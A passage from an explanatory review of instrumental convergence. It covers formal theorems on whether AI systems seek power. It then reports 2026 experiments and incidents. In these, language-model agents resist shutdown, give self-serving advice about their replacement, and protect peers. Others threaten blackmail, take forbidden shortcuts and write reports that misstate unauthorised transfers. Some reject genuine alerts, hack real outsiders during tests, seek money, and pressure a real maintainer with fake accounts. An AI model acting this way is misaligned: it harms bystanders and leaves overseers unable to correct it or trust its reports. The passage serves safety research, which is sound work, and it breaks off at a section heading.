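Benson-Tilsen and Soares specify the agent's preferences about the human region. Gallow instead supposes that we know nothing about what a superintelligence wants, and works out which choices it would probably make. He uses a number to represent how much the AI wants each possible outcome, and draws the numbers at random under three conditions. The numbers all have the same expected value, each is as likely to be a given amount above that value as below it, and each is independent of the others.

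In a one-off choice between two options, the AI is then equally likely to prefer either. With three options, it has at least a 25 per cent chance of picking each one, and with four, at least 12.5 per cent. Even so, Gallow finds three biases.

The AI is more likely to pick options that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average of the values of its possible outcomes, and averages tend to be middling. An option with a certain outcome is more likely to be the worst on the list, but also more likely to be the best, and the AI picks the best. (Gallow proves this for numbers that follow a bell curve.)

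The AI is also biased towards keeping its desires in many simple cases. Suppose it will choose between *a* and *b* tomorrow, but could first rewrite its desires to make sure it chooses *a*. If it keeps its desires, it can get either *a* or *b* with its current desires, whichever it now prefers. If it rewrites them, it gets a third outcome, *a* with new desires. When the values it now places on these three outcomes come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times in three, because each outcome is equally likely to be the best and two of them are available only if it keeps its desires.

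The last bias is towards choices that leave more options for later. Suppose an AI sees a different prize each day for 100 days and can take only one. The first prize will be its favourite only one time in 100, so it will nearly always wait.

Gallow does not find a general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking. The option that leaves an AI with more choices later may also be the one more likely to kill it. He imagines an AI that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing opens up more possible choices, so an AI with random desires would probably play. Killing everyone might reduce the number of choices an AI faced, since other agents tend to force decisions on it. A bias can also be too small to make an outcome likely. Someone picking a number up to a billion is more likely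 to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't pick either.

A commenter on a draft of Gallow's paper objected that he was comparing the wrong things. Suppose an AI has a million steps in which to change the world. It could make small changes throughout, or spend the first step on better technology and then make changes ten times as large. Any one complete plan is as likely to beat any other as to lose to it, but most of the best plans might still begin with technology. Gallow replied that two of the biases described in his paper have opposite effects here. Plans that open up more choices are more numerous, but they also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger.

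The commenter then proposed a version in which nothing happens by chance and better technology doesn't add to the number of choices, so neither bias applies. Technology's value then depends on whether the AI's goal assigns similar values to similar worlds. If it does, large changes let the AI reach worlds much better than the present one. If the value of every world is a separate random draw, a million nearby worlds vary as much in value as a million distant ones, so large changes bring no advantage.

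Under Gallow's third condition, the value of each possible world is drawn independently, which removes much of the usual reason to want resources. An AI that wants digits of pi doesn't meet that condition, because it always slightly prefers a world with one more digit, so his failure to find a bias towards resources is weak evidence about such an AI.

### Power as a set of reachable lotteries

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) makes fewer assumptions about how the random goals arise. The agent moves through a branching tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of final outcomes. Each strategy gives every outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls this list of probabilities a lottery. *L*(*t*) is the set of lotteries the agent can bring about from position *t*. The agent has more power when this set is larger.

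He defines "larger" in several ways, of which two matter most:

- **Inclusion:** *L*(*t*₂) ⊂ *L*(*t*₁). From *t*₁, the agent can bring about every lottery that it could from *t*₂, and at least one more.
- **Interiority:** *L*(*t*₂) lies inside *L*(*t*₁) without touching its edge. From *t*₁, the agent can take any lottery available from *t*₂ and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Extra money or computing power might have this effect if it made the agent better at everything it tried.

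Tarsney then gives the agent a random utility function, which assigns each outcome a number from 0 to 1. He assumes that no outcome is favored over another, that every range of utilities has some chance of occurring, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all the outcomes.

By Proposition 1, if *L*(*t*₂) ⊂ *L*(*t*₁), a random agent is more likely to choose *t*₁ than *t*₂, because it can always do at least as well from *t*₁ and, for some utility functions, can do better. By Proposition 2, if *L*(*t*₂) lies in the interior of *L*(*t*₁), the agent chooses *t*₁ with probability 1, because it can always shift a little probability towards an outcome it likes more. In this second case, the agent would also accept a small risk of something bad to reach *t*₁.

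Proposition 5 limits such predictions by showing that no complete ranking of positions, ≽, can guarantee that a random agent is at least as likely to choose *t*₁ as *t*₂ whenever *t*₁ ≽ *t*₂. To see why, suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate an outcome of its choice, leaving an equal chance of each of the other nine. In another, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

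| Agent | Expected utility from eliminating one outcome | Expected utility from boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (one outcome is worth 0, the others 1) | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please (one outcome is worth 1, the others 0) | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The first agent wants to avoid the one outcome it dislikes, and the second wants a better chance of the one outcome it likes. We can't say which position a random agent would probably choose unless we know which kind is more common.

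Tarsney argues that survival gives an agent more power. A destroyed agent can bring about only one lottery, while a surviving agent could bring about roughly the same one by doing nothing, and could usually bring about others too. Gallow disagrees, and lets the AI care about how an outcome comes about, including its own actions along the way. If every outcome includes a record of the path to it, two different paths never lead to the same outcome. Neither set of lotteries can then contain the other, so Propositions 1 and 2 never apply.

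Tarsney's treatment is better for an AI that cares only about how many digits exist at the end, while Gallow's is better for one that might dislike fighting or prefer not to interrupt its calculations.

### One winner or many rivals

Real options rarely satisfy inclusion or interiority, because getting one thing usually means giving up another. Tarsney concedes this, but thinks his results are more informative about an AI that has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position is better for any goal. Absolute power is probably impossible in practice, but near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive.

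Whether an AI would try to gain near-absolute power depends on its chance of success and on what it would otherwise get. Suppose that such power is worth about 1 to the AI, that a failed attempt is worth 0, and that it expects *u* if it doesn't try. Trying is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above *u*. An AI that expects 0.9 without trying needs a chance above 90%, while one that expects 0.01 needs only a chance above 1%. An AI that wanted to fill the galaxy with computers, but expected people to confine it to a few data centres, would be like the second.

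An AI among rivals of similar strength would have less to gain from seeking power and a smaller chance of success. Tarsney compares this to the present human world, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power, and seeking more power is risky and rules out a quiet private life. The AI would mostly face trade-offs of the kind in Proposition 5, so we might be able to predict fairly little about what it would do from the fact that power is useful.

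Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise expect an indifferent AI to cooperate with humans only while it is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Both arguments are most worrying if one AI becomes far more powerful than everyone else, and none of the theorems shows how likely that is.

### Dreamland and the trained agent

Turner and colleagues, Gallow and Tarsney all consider goals chosen at random, or treat every rearrangement of a goal equally. The usual justification is the orthogonality thesis, but even if an AI could have almost any goal, some goals may be more likely than others. An AI trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. Gallow calls this a fair concern and sets it aside, and Tarsney offers no argument that real AIs will have goals that are close to random.

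One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues is that the theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not disempowering humanity. He calls this premise shifting. An AI could keep its options open to save the whales, for example. The objection is correct as far as the theorems go, because Turner and colleagues only conjecture the step from keeping options open to taking resources from others.

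He also objects that the danger would be easy to remove. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states in which the AI does things like counting sheep. The AI can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. In the example of the two doors, putting 300 sheep-counting rooms behind the first door would make it the better choice 99 times in 100.

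Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two unattractive replies. They could accept that most AIs would enter Dreamland, but then designers could make AIs safe by telling them about it. Or they could say that a clever AI would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them similarly. But then the number of states doesn't determine what the AI will do, and the argument that AIs would avoid shutdown relied on counting states.

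The second reply is more plausible, and it affects both sides' arguments. An AI whose goal is to compute digits of pi would get none in Dreamland, however many ways of counting sheep there were, so Dreamland would not protect anyone from it. But the AI would avoid shutdown because it can't compute digits while switched off, not because of the number of states. Counting states is informative only when they differ in ways that matter to the AI's goal.

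Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged ones. Suppose an agent in the eight-state example values shutdown at 3, the left-hand corners at 2 and the right-hand corners at 1. It will shut down, even though it would go right if the values of shutdown and a right-hand corner were swapped. Similarly, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He could also blackmail or murder her, so most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal. Adding more crimes to the list doesn't make him any more likely to commit one, because his values came from his upbringing rather than a random rearrangement.

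This is a strong objection to using the theorems to predict what trained AIs will do. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. How hard depends on how training works, which their model leaves out.

The objection doesn't affect Benson-Tilsen and Soares's second theorem, because it involves no random draws. It applies to any agent that is indifferent to a region, can extract resources from it while using few of its own, and has a use for those resources. This makes it more relevant to what an indifferent AI would do than the theorems about most goals, though it can't show that training would produce such an agent.

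### Gaining power and taking it from people

None of these theorems proves that humans would lose power if AIs gained it, which is the step Bales found missing. Turner and colleagues say that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. They mention experiments in which an agent that minimised a human's influence over a two-player game behaved like an enemy, and other work in which agents that maximised human influence were helpful. But unlike an indifferent AI, those agents had goals that referred to the human's influence.

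The region model treats humans as part of the region's state and doesn't measure what they are able to do. If an AI covered an empty desert with solar panels, it would take resources from the human region, but people might have as much power as before. The second theorem applies equally to this case and to one where the AI covers the world's farmland and people starve.

Tarsney gives an example in which nobody's power reduces anyone else's. Some friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that they would all accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. He expects power to be at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way to each other, but he leaves the exact conditions for others to work out. For example, if people want a field for wheat and an AI wants it for computers, they can't both decide how it is used.

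## Experiments that test language models for instrumental goals

No theorem can show which goals training produces, so researchers have begun to put trained systems in situations where survival, resources or extra access would help with a task. Nearly all of these tests use language models, which are AIs trained first on large amounts of text and then to follow instructions and solve problems. In many of them the model works as an agent, meaning it can run commands, change files and see the results.

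An agent that takes extra resources may have worked out that they would help, but it may also have misread its instructions or repeated a habit from training. To learn whether usefulness matters, researchers need a comparison case in which the agent can do the same thing but gains nothing from it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent moving around a grid reliably fetched a key that it needed to open a door, but a key that opened nothing also affected where it went.

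### Forbidden shortcuts at work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, used that comparison to test ten models. They set up seven office computer tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It could scale services back and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Shortcuts in other tasks included running a job under an account with more privileges and interfering with a scheduled shutdown.

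Each model did each task three times in eight versions, which makes 1,680 runs. A program checked what had happened to the files and accounts, so the main results did not depend on anyone's reading of the model's words. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The rate varied a good deal between versions, each of which had 210 runs:

| Version of the task | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
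|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route open | 1.9% |
| The same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route blocked | 17.6% |

The fourth and fifth rows come closest to a direct test of the instrumental thesis. The agents have the same permission in both, and the behaviour almost disappears when it no longer helps. But using a permitted shortcut is harmless, so this comparison shows only that the agents respond to whether the behaviour is useful. The last row shows that some of them will also break a rule when they can't finish the task otherwise.

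Most did not. In one blocked version of the budget task, GLM-5.1 moved the credits and noted that finance would reconcile the transfer later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked version with the Gemini models on three tasks, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report being stuck cut this to 4 of 18.

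The agents usually tried the approved route first, and the researchers found no coherent planning against the users. The main weakness is that the tasks were short and had no live users or lasting consequences. Some of the shortcuts are also only loosely related to the goals on Bostrom's list.

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, found similarly low rates with another method. They had seven models administer a Linux computer through ten consecutive tasks, 2,800 in total, and looked for actions beyond what each task required, such as hoarding resources or securing lasting access. An AI judge flagged 51 tasks. Human reviewers overturned 11, leaving 40, or 1.4 per cent of all tasks. The corrected rates for individual models ranged from 0 to 5.6 per cent.

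In some runs, the researchers warned the model that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of its tests. With this warning alone, the judge flagged 7 tasks out of 700, compared with 14 without it, so the threat did not raise the rate. It did affect Claude Opus 4.6, which often went back to repair tasks it had failed and wrote openly that it was trying to get above 70 per cent. This is a kind of self-preservation, but the model pursued it by doing its assigned work better. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of flagged tasks. It tended to start the next job on the list before anyone asked, and Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to confusion.

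They also told the judge not to count the use of unneeded administrator rights where that was standard practice, which lowers the rates. They scored refusals to stop separately. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of genuine security alerts that ordered it to abandon its task, because it mistook them for messages from an attacker. Whether that counts as resisting control or as sensible caution depends on how convincing the model should have found the alerts.

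### What reinforcement learning does to the rate

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so this is the training stage where we might most expect a model to learn strategies that help with many tasks. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) looked for such strategies in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. The model learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether a solution is correct.

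The researchers gave 16 of these copies the same 76 written scenarios, from a benchmark called InstrumentalEval. The scenarios cover behaviours such as avoiding shutdown, making copies of oneself and deceiving people. GPT-4o, acting as judge, decided whether each answer showed instrumental reasoning of the relevant kind. It found such reasoning in:

- 25.0 per cent of answers after training on examples;
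- 38.2 per cent after training on pairs;
- 46.1 per cent at the highest point, early in reinforcement learning;
- 11.8 per cent at the end.

In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5 per cent after the examples to 22.4 per cent at the end. The researchers did not test that model in between.

Most of the rise in the smaller model came before reinforcement learning began. The peak is also the highest of many noisy readings, and the copies on either side of it scored 34.2 and 38.2 per cent. The later fall is the firmer result. Between the first copy and the last, 13 scenarios stopped producing instrumental reasoning and 3 started to. (The paper gives two different sets of p-values for this drop, all below 0.05.)

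This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning steadily makes models more inclined to seek power. However, a model gains nothing from survival or extra resources when its reward depends on getting a sum right, which Alparslan and colleagues suggest as one reason for their result. By contrast, money and continued operation would help an AI earn its reward if it were trained to run a business for a year.

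Part of the fall may also have a simpler explanation. The researchers cut off every response at 1,024 tokens (several hundred words). If reinforcement learning made the model reason for longer, fewer responses would have reached a plan for the judge to score.

### Advising on one's own replacement

Asking a model whether it wants to survive reveals little, since training may have taught it to say no. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether a model's advice was inconsistent when its role changed. They generated 1,000 scenarios in which an organisation might replace one AI with another whose average test scores are up to five percentage points higher. Each model gave advice on each scenario twice, once as the current system and once as the replacement.

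The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommends keeping the current system when it plays that system, and replacing it when it plays the replacement. A model that ignored its role and gave the same recommendation both times would score 0. A model that chose at random each time would score 25 per cent, because it would have a one-in-two chance of favouring itself in each role.

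Across 23 models, the rate of inconsistent advice ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4 Fast, and 13 models scored above 40 per cent. When playing the current system, models often brought up costs of switching that nobody had mentioned. As a control, Migliarini and colleagues asked some of the models to advise on the same decision as an outsider. That advice agreed more with what the models said as the replacement than with what they said as the current system, so the inconsistency came mainly from the role under threat.

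The main weakness is that the test asks a model to play a part. The model may argue for whichever system the prompt calls "you" without caring who wins, as a lawyer can for different clients. One Qwen model's result fell from 76.6 to 32.1 per cent when the prompt told it to accept replacement, and its reasoning version's fell from 33.2 to 3.2 per cent. Survival also doesn't help the model with any task in these scenarios, so even a sincere wish to survive would not be an instrumental goal.

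A low score isn't always a sign of good judgement either. When the researchers used real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to give way to nearly any rival, including some with worse results.

Models sometimes protect others too. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) reports that all eight models tested acted at times to save another AI from shutdown, although nobody had given them that goal. A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026), replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad assessment. The four models in that comparison protected the human about as much as the AI. Protecting the human was misconduct, since the models had instructions to assess honestly, but an AI that gave no weight to people would have no reason to do it.

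The replication also tested an OLMo-3-7B model at three stages of its training. The kinds of misconduct changed between stages, but the combined rate hardly moved, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 per cent. So the fall that Alparslan and colleagues found may not extend to other behaviours, even within one family of models.

### The dispute about shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research found much higher rates in an experiment first published in 2025. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) treats it as the most comprehensive study of whether models resist shutdown. Schlatter's team asked 13 models to solve maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to continue with the problems anyway.

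Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Adding that Grok 4 should comply even if this interfered with its task left its rate at 67 per cent. Telling it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced the rate to 2 per cent.

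Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda offered a mundane explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The model has two orders, to finish the problems and to let itself be shut down, and it can't obey both. They ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times in each condition, and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied:

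- 7 per cent of the time with no advance instruction about shutdown;
- 84 per cent of the time when the prompt told it to allow shutdown;
- 100 per cent of the time when the prompt also made clear that this came before the maths.

The model still complied 100 per cent of the time when the researchers told it that a newer model would replace it and that its own copy would be wiped. The clarified instructions worked equally well on o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. In another control, the order to shut down came after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time, even with the original instructions.

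Palisade's researchers had also tried clearer instructions, with less success. Their wording was again less effective when Google DeepMind used it in its own set-up, so the difference was at least partly due to the phrasing. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes how a participant in a course project then reran Palisade's code on o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with an ordinary instruction to allow shutdown, and in none of 100 with wording modelled on Google DeepMind's. With no cases in 100 runs, the true rate could still be up to about 3 per cent.

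In the discussion under Google DeepMind's post, one commenter objected to the word "ambiguity", arguing that the models saw that staying on would help them finish the task but gave more weight to a clear order when they had one. One of the post's authors replied by distinguishing narrow instrumental convergence, where a model avoids shutdown because it would stop the current task, from general instrumental convergence, where training has left the model inclined to preserve itself whenever it can. The author thought the narrow kind explained everything in these experiments. The commenter answered that the narrow kind had always been the concern, and that a smarter AI would apply the same reasoning to more situations.

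The commenter describes the thesis correctly. Omohundro's chess robot needs no general desire to survive to resist being unplugged. The control with the finished task fits this well. The models had nothing left to do, so they had no reason to stay on, and they didn't resist. The two explanations are compatible because unclear instructions allowed the models to put the task first, and a model that does so has a reason to keep running.

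But the author is right that the results don't show a preference strong enough to override a clear order. An AI that cared only about digits of pi would not start obeying because someone worded the order better.

Thorstad gives four reasons not to extrapolate from Schlatter's results to catastrophes. The resistance did no serious harm, the evidence is one study of one task, most of the stubborn resistance came from one of the 13 models, and clearer instructions removed it in the others. The first reason is the most important. A model might finish a maths quiz against orders and still stop if carrying on would hurt someone, and we can't tell from the experiment whether it would.

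### What can distort the rates

Researchers often design a scenario to bring out the behaviour they are looking for. In a well-known 2025 test by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an AI read a fictional company's emails and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Several models threatened to reveal the affair. According to Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, the researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options. The rate in such a test indicates how models act when they have few alternatives, but not how often ordinary work will put them in that position.

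In the table from *Instrumental Choices*, blocking the approved route made forbidden shortcuts about nine times as common. The wording of the prompt also matters. Chin reports that OpenAI's o1 tried to disable its monitoring in about 5 per cent of tests when the prompt strongly emphasised its goal, and in less than 1 per cent without that emphasis. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a 2026 study by Mia Hopman and colleagues, where scheming was rare in realistic settings but sensitive to prompts that encouraged the model to act independently. Anthropic (2026) presents its latest simulations as an active search for misbehaviour. Such a search can reveal what misbehaviour is possible, but it gives a poor estimate of how common it is.

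A model may also detect that it is being tested, which could raise or lower the rate at which it resists shutdown. Google DeepMind found that in a third of the runs where Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply, its written reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Failures were rarer when the model had been warned in advance, but 89 per cent of them included such speculation. A model that treats shutdown as part of a puzzle may resist more than it would in real use.

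In Anthropic's blackmail test, by contrast, Claude blackmailed more often when its reasoning treated the situation as real. Migliarini and colleagues added the words "This is an evaluation" to their prompts. The self-preservation rate of the reasoning version of the Qwen model then fell from 33.2 to 19.7 per cent, but the rate varied so much between runs that the drop could be chance. They also altered the internal activity of two models to suppress signs that the models suspected a test. If the models had been hiding a wish to survive, their self-preservation rates should have risen, but neither rate did.

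Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found 11 clear mentions of being tested in 1,680 runs, ten of them in runs where the agent behaved well. This count gives only a lower limit on how often the models suspected a test, because a model could suspect one without writing about it.

Another problem is that AI judges can disagree when they score text instead of actions. Alparslan and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash rescore the answers that GPT-4o had scored, and the two models agreed 68.75 per cent of the time on average. At the peak, they agreed on only 55 per cent of answers. GPT-4o scored 46 per cent of the answers at that point as a yes, so a judge guessing at random would have agreed with it about half the time.

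Agreement on the final copy was much higher, at 88 per cent. However, GPT-4o marked 67 of the 76 answers "no", so a judge that marked every answer "no" would have agreed with it exactly as often.

Even perfect agreement would not show that a model would do what it wrote. Text can also make an agent look better than it is. In some runs of *Instrumental Choices*, the agent's final report contradicted its actions, for instance by describing an unauthorised transfer as approved by finance. Checking the accounts instead of the report avoids this problem.

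### From these models to a much more capable one

Some causes of a low rate are less likely than others to persist in a more capable AI. Grok 4 Fast had a rate of zero in *SysAdmin*, but it gave up on hard tasks after four or five attempts. Across all models, the judge flagged 8.7 per cent of tasks that took 16 to 20 steps and only 1.0 per cent of those that took five or fewer. A more persistent successor to Grok 4 Fast might well behave worse.

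GPT-5.5's restraint in the budget task is better evidence, because the model had a tool that would have solved the problem and reported the shortfall instead of using it. This suggests it gave its instructions real weight. But it gave up only the completion of one small job. A far more capable AI, like the pi computer, would often have more to gain from disobeying and a smaller risk of being stopped, and its instructions would have to outweigh both.

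The experiments also don't show a consistent trend that we could extend to more powerful models. Migliarini and colleagues found no clear relation between self-preservation and scores on a hard science test. The larger OLMo model showed more instrumental reasoning than the smaller one at the two stages where researchers tested both, but larger Qwen models generally did less to protect their peers. More reasoning increased this protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2.

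The number of runs is also too small to rule out rare shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.6 took none in 168 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8 per cent. If the rate were 1 per cent and each situation were independent, the chance of at least one shortcut in 100 similar situations would be 63 per cent. Most ordinary jobs give agents no incentive to take such shortcuts, but companies run agents a huge number of times, and some agents have already harmed outsiders.

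If an AI could reliably recognise tests, a misbehaviour rate of zero would mean very little, because even an AI that cared only about pi would behave well if it expected to be retrained or switched off for misbehaving. A low rate is even harder to interpret if the model was trained against that particular test. Chin reports that one kind of training cut Claude's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and that newer Claude models score at or near zero. The models may have better values, or they may have learned only to avoid blackmail. Migliarini and colleagues ask developers not to train models on their benchmark, because doing so could hide the bias without removing its cause.

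High rates are no easier to extrapolate, since adding one sentence took GPT-5 from nearly always resisting shutdown to never resisting it. The experiments do show that present models sometimes protect themselves or take resources because it helps with a task, and that they do so more often when nothing else will work. This supports answering yes to the first question in the chain, whether AIs seek resources, at least for some models some of the time. The experiments provide almost no evidence on the second question, because none of the tasks could use unlimited resources. In the budget task, for example, GLM-5.1 took exactly the 500 credits it was short.

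## AI agents that harmed outsiders while pursuing a task

Those experiments used invented companies and colleagues, but in 2026 AI agents also attacked real people and companies that had nothing to do with their tasks. Most of the agents were taking "capture the flag" tests, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. To measure hacking ability, the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The agents could also reach the real internet, in some cases only because of a set-up mistake.

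An agent may attack an outsider because it mistakes them for part of the test, or it may know they are real and give that no weight, which would be indifference. Researchers can partly separate the two by replaying a recorded run, changed only so that the agent learns the outsider is real. If the agent then stops, it was probably mistaken before. If it carries on, a mistake can't be the whole explanation.

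### Wrong targets

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents involving seven test runs. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in the chat application of a fictional company. After failing for most of the session, it found a real company with almost the same name, downloaded its users' email addresses and deleted an account. The model wrote that the website was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run, the model went on to act against the company in:

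- 69 per cent of replays with nothing added;
- 67 per cent when a domain record showed that the business was years old;
- 23 per cent when the site displayed a notice forbidding access;
- none when a message from the operator prohibited it.

So the model's main error was about permission. It was also careless, since it questioned its permission in only 1.5 per cent of replays. These figures don't show whether it cared about the company's users, because both a conscientious security tester and an AI that followed orders but gave people no weight would respond to a ban on access.

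OpenAI disclosed a similar mix-up in which its models broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional target, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Google and Meta have also confirmed cases. In Google's case, a model gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

Two of Anthropic's other incidents began when the practice target stopped working. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the test, but the command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into an outsider's machine, which it mistook for part of the exercise. The model seems to have been stuck in a task it couldn't quit rather than determined to achieve a goal.

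The other model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, lost its target when the test environment shut the target down. The model investigated whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into neighbouring systems. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. But it backed off within ten turns in only 5.5 per cent of Anthropic's replays of that moment. It backed off every time if the researchers inserted into its reasoning a statement that the situation was real. When the instructions offered a way to quit without penalty, it always quit soon after losing its target. The model's beliefs about its victims affected its actions, but it too readily accepted beliefs that allowed it to continue.

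### Looking for money

Anthropic was most concerned about the remaining incident. To reach its target, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository where programmers find code to install. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that check new software, but Mythos 5 used one firm's leaked credentials to enter that firm's live database.

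The model needed an account to publish the software, and the account required an email address. It tried to get a phone number to register an email address, but the number cost money. Nobody had asked it to acquire money, but it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free email provider.

This instrumental resource-seeking occurred outside any experiment designed to produce it. The model looked for money because money would have helped with its task, as Omohundro's argument predicts. But it searched only briefly, and only for enough to buy a phone number.

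Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the evidence from the run, one piece at a time, and they judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, only 1 per cent of the model's actions were followed by a clear statement from it that such evidence was real.

The researchers then added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it still took out-of-bounds actions in about 45 per cent. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the software by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22 per cent of replays.

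### The maintainer who was real

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Cyber Daily reports that they had also misconfigured the tasks, so the tasks had no apparent solution. They hadn't told the models to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

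In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. After a student warned the maintainer, the agent used another account to try to discredit the student, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The attack failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

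Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas". AISI was at first unsure how far Mythos 5 had recognised that they were real, according to a technical report that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) looked for an answer by replaying the run in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real.

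They used each version of the summary in two ways. In some runs, they let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns, while a program made up realistic responses to the model's commands so that nothing reached the internet. In others, they asked the model directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its attack rate didn't fall. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers counted a run as an attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer. When they also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

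When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. In 90 per cent of its answers, it cited a file in the project meant for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12 per cent, it treated the 2026 date as a sign of a simulation. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid reason, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this a form of motivated reasoning, and suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. They had little information about the training, so their evidence for this cause is indirect.

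Five of the six other models in the researchers' main comparison also frequently attacked when they said it would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what models said and what they did in just three models, all made by Anthropic.

### Knowing about a harm and giving it weight

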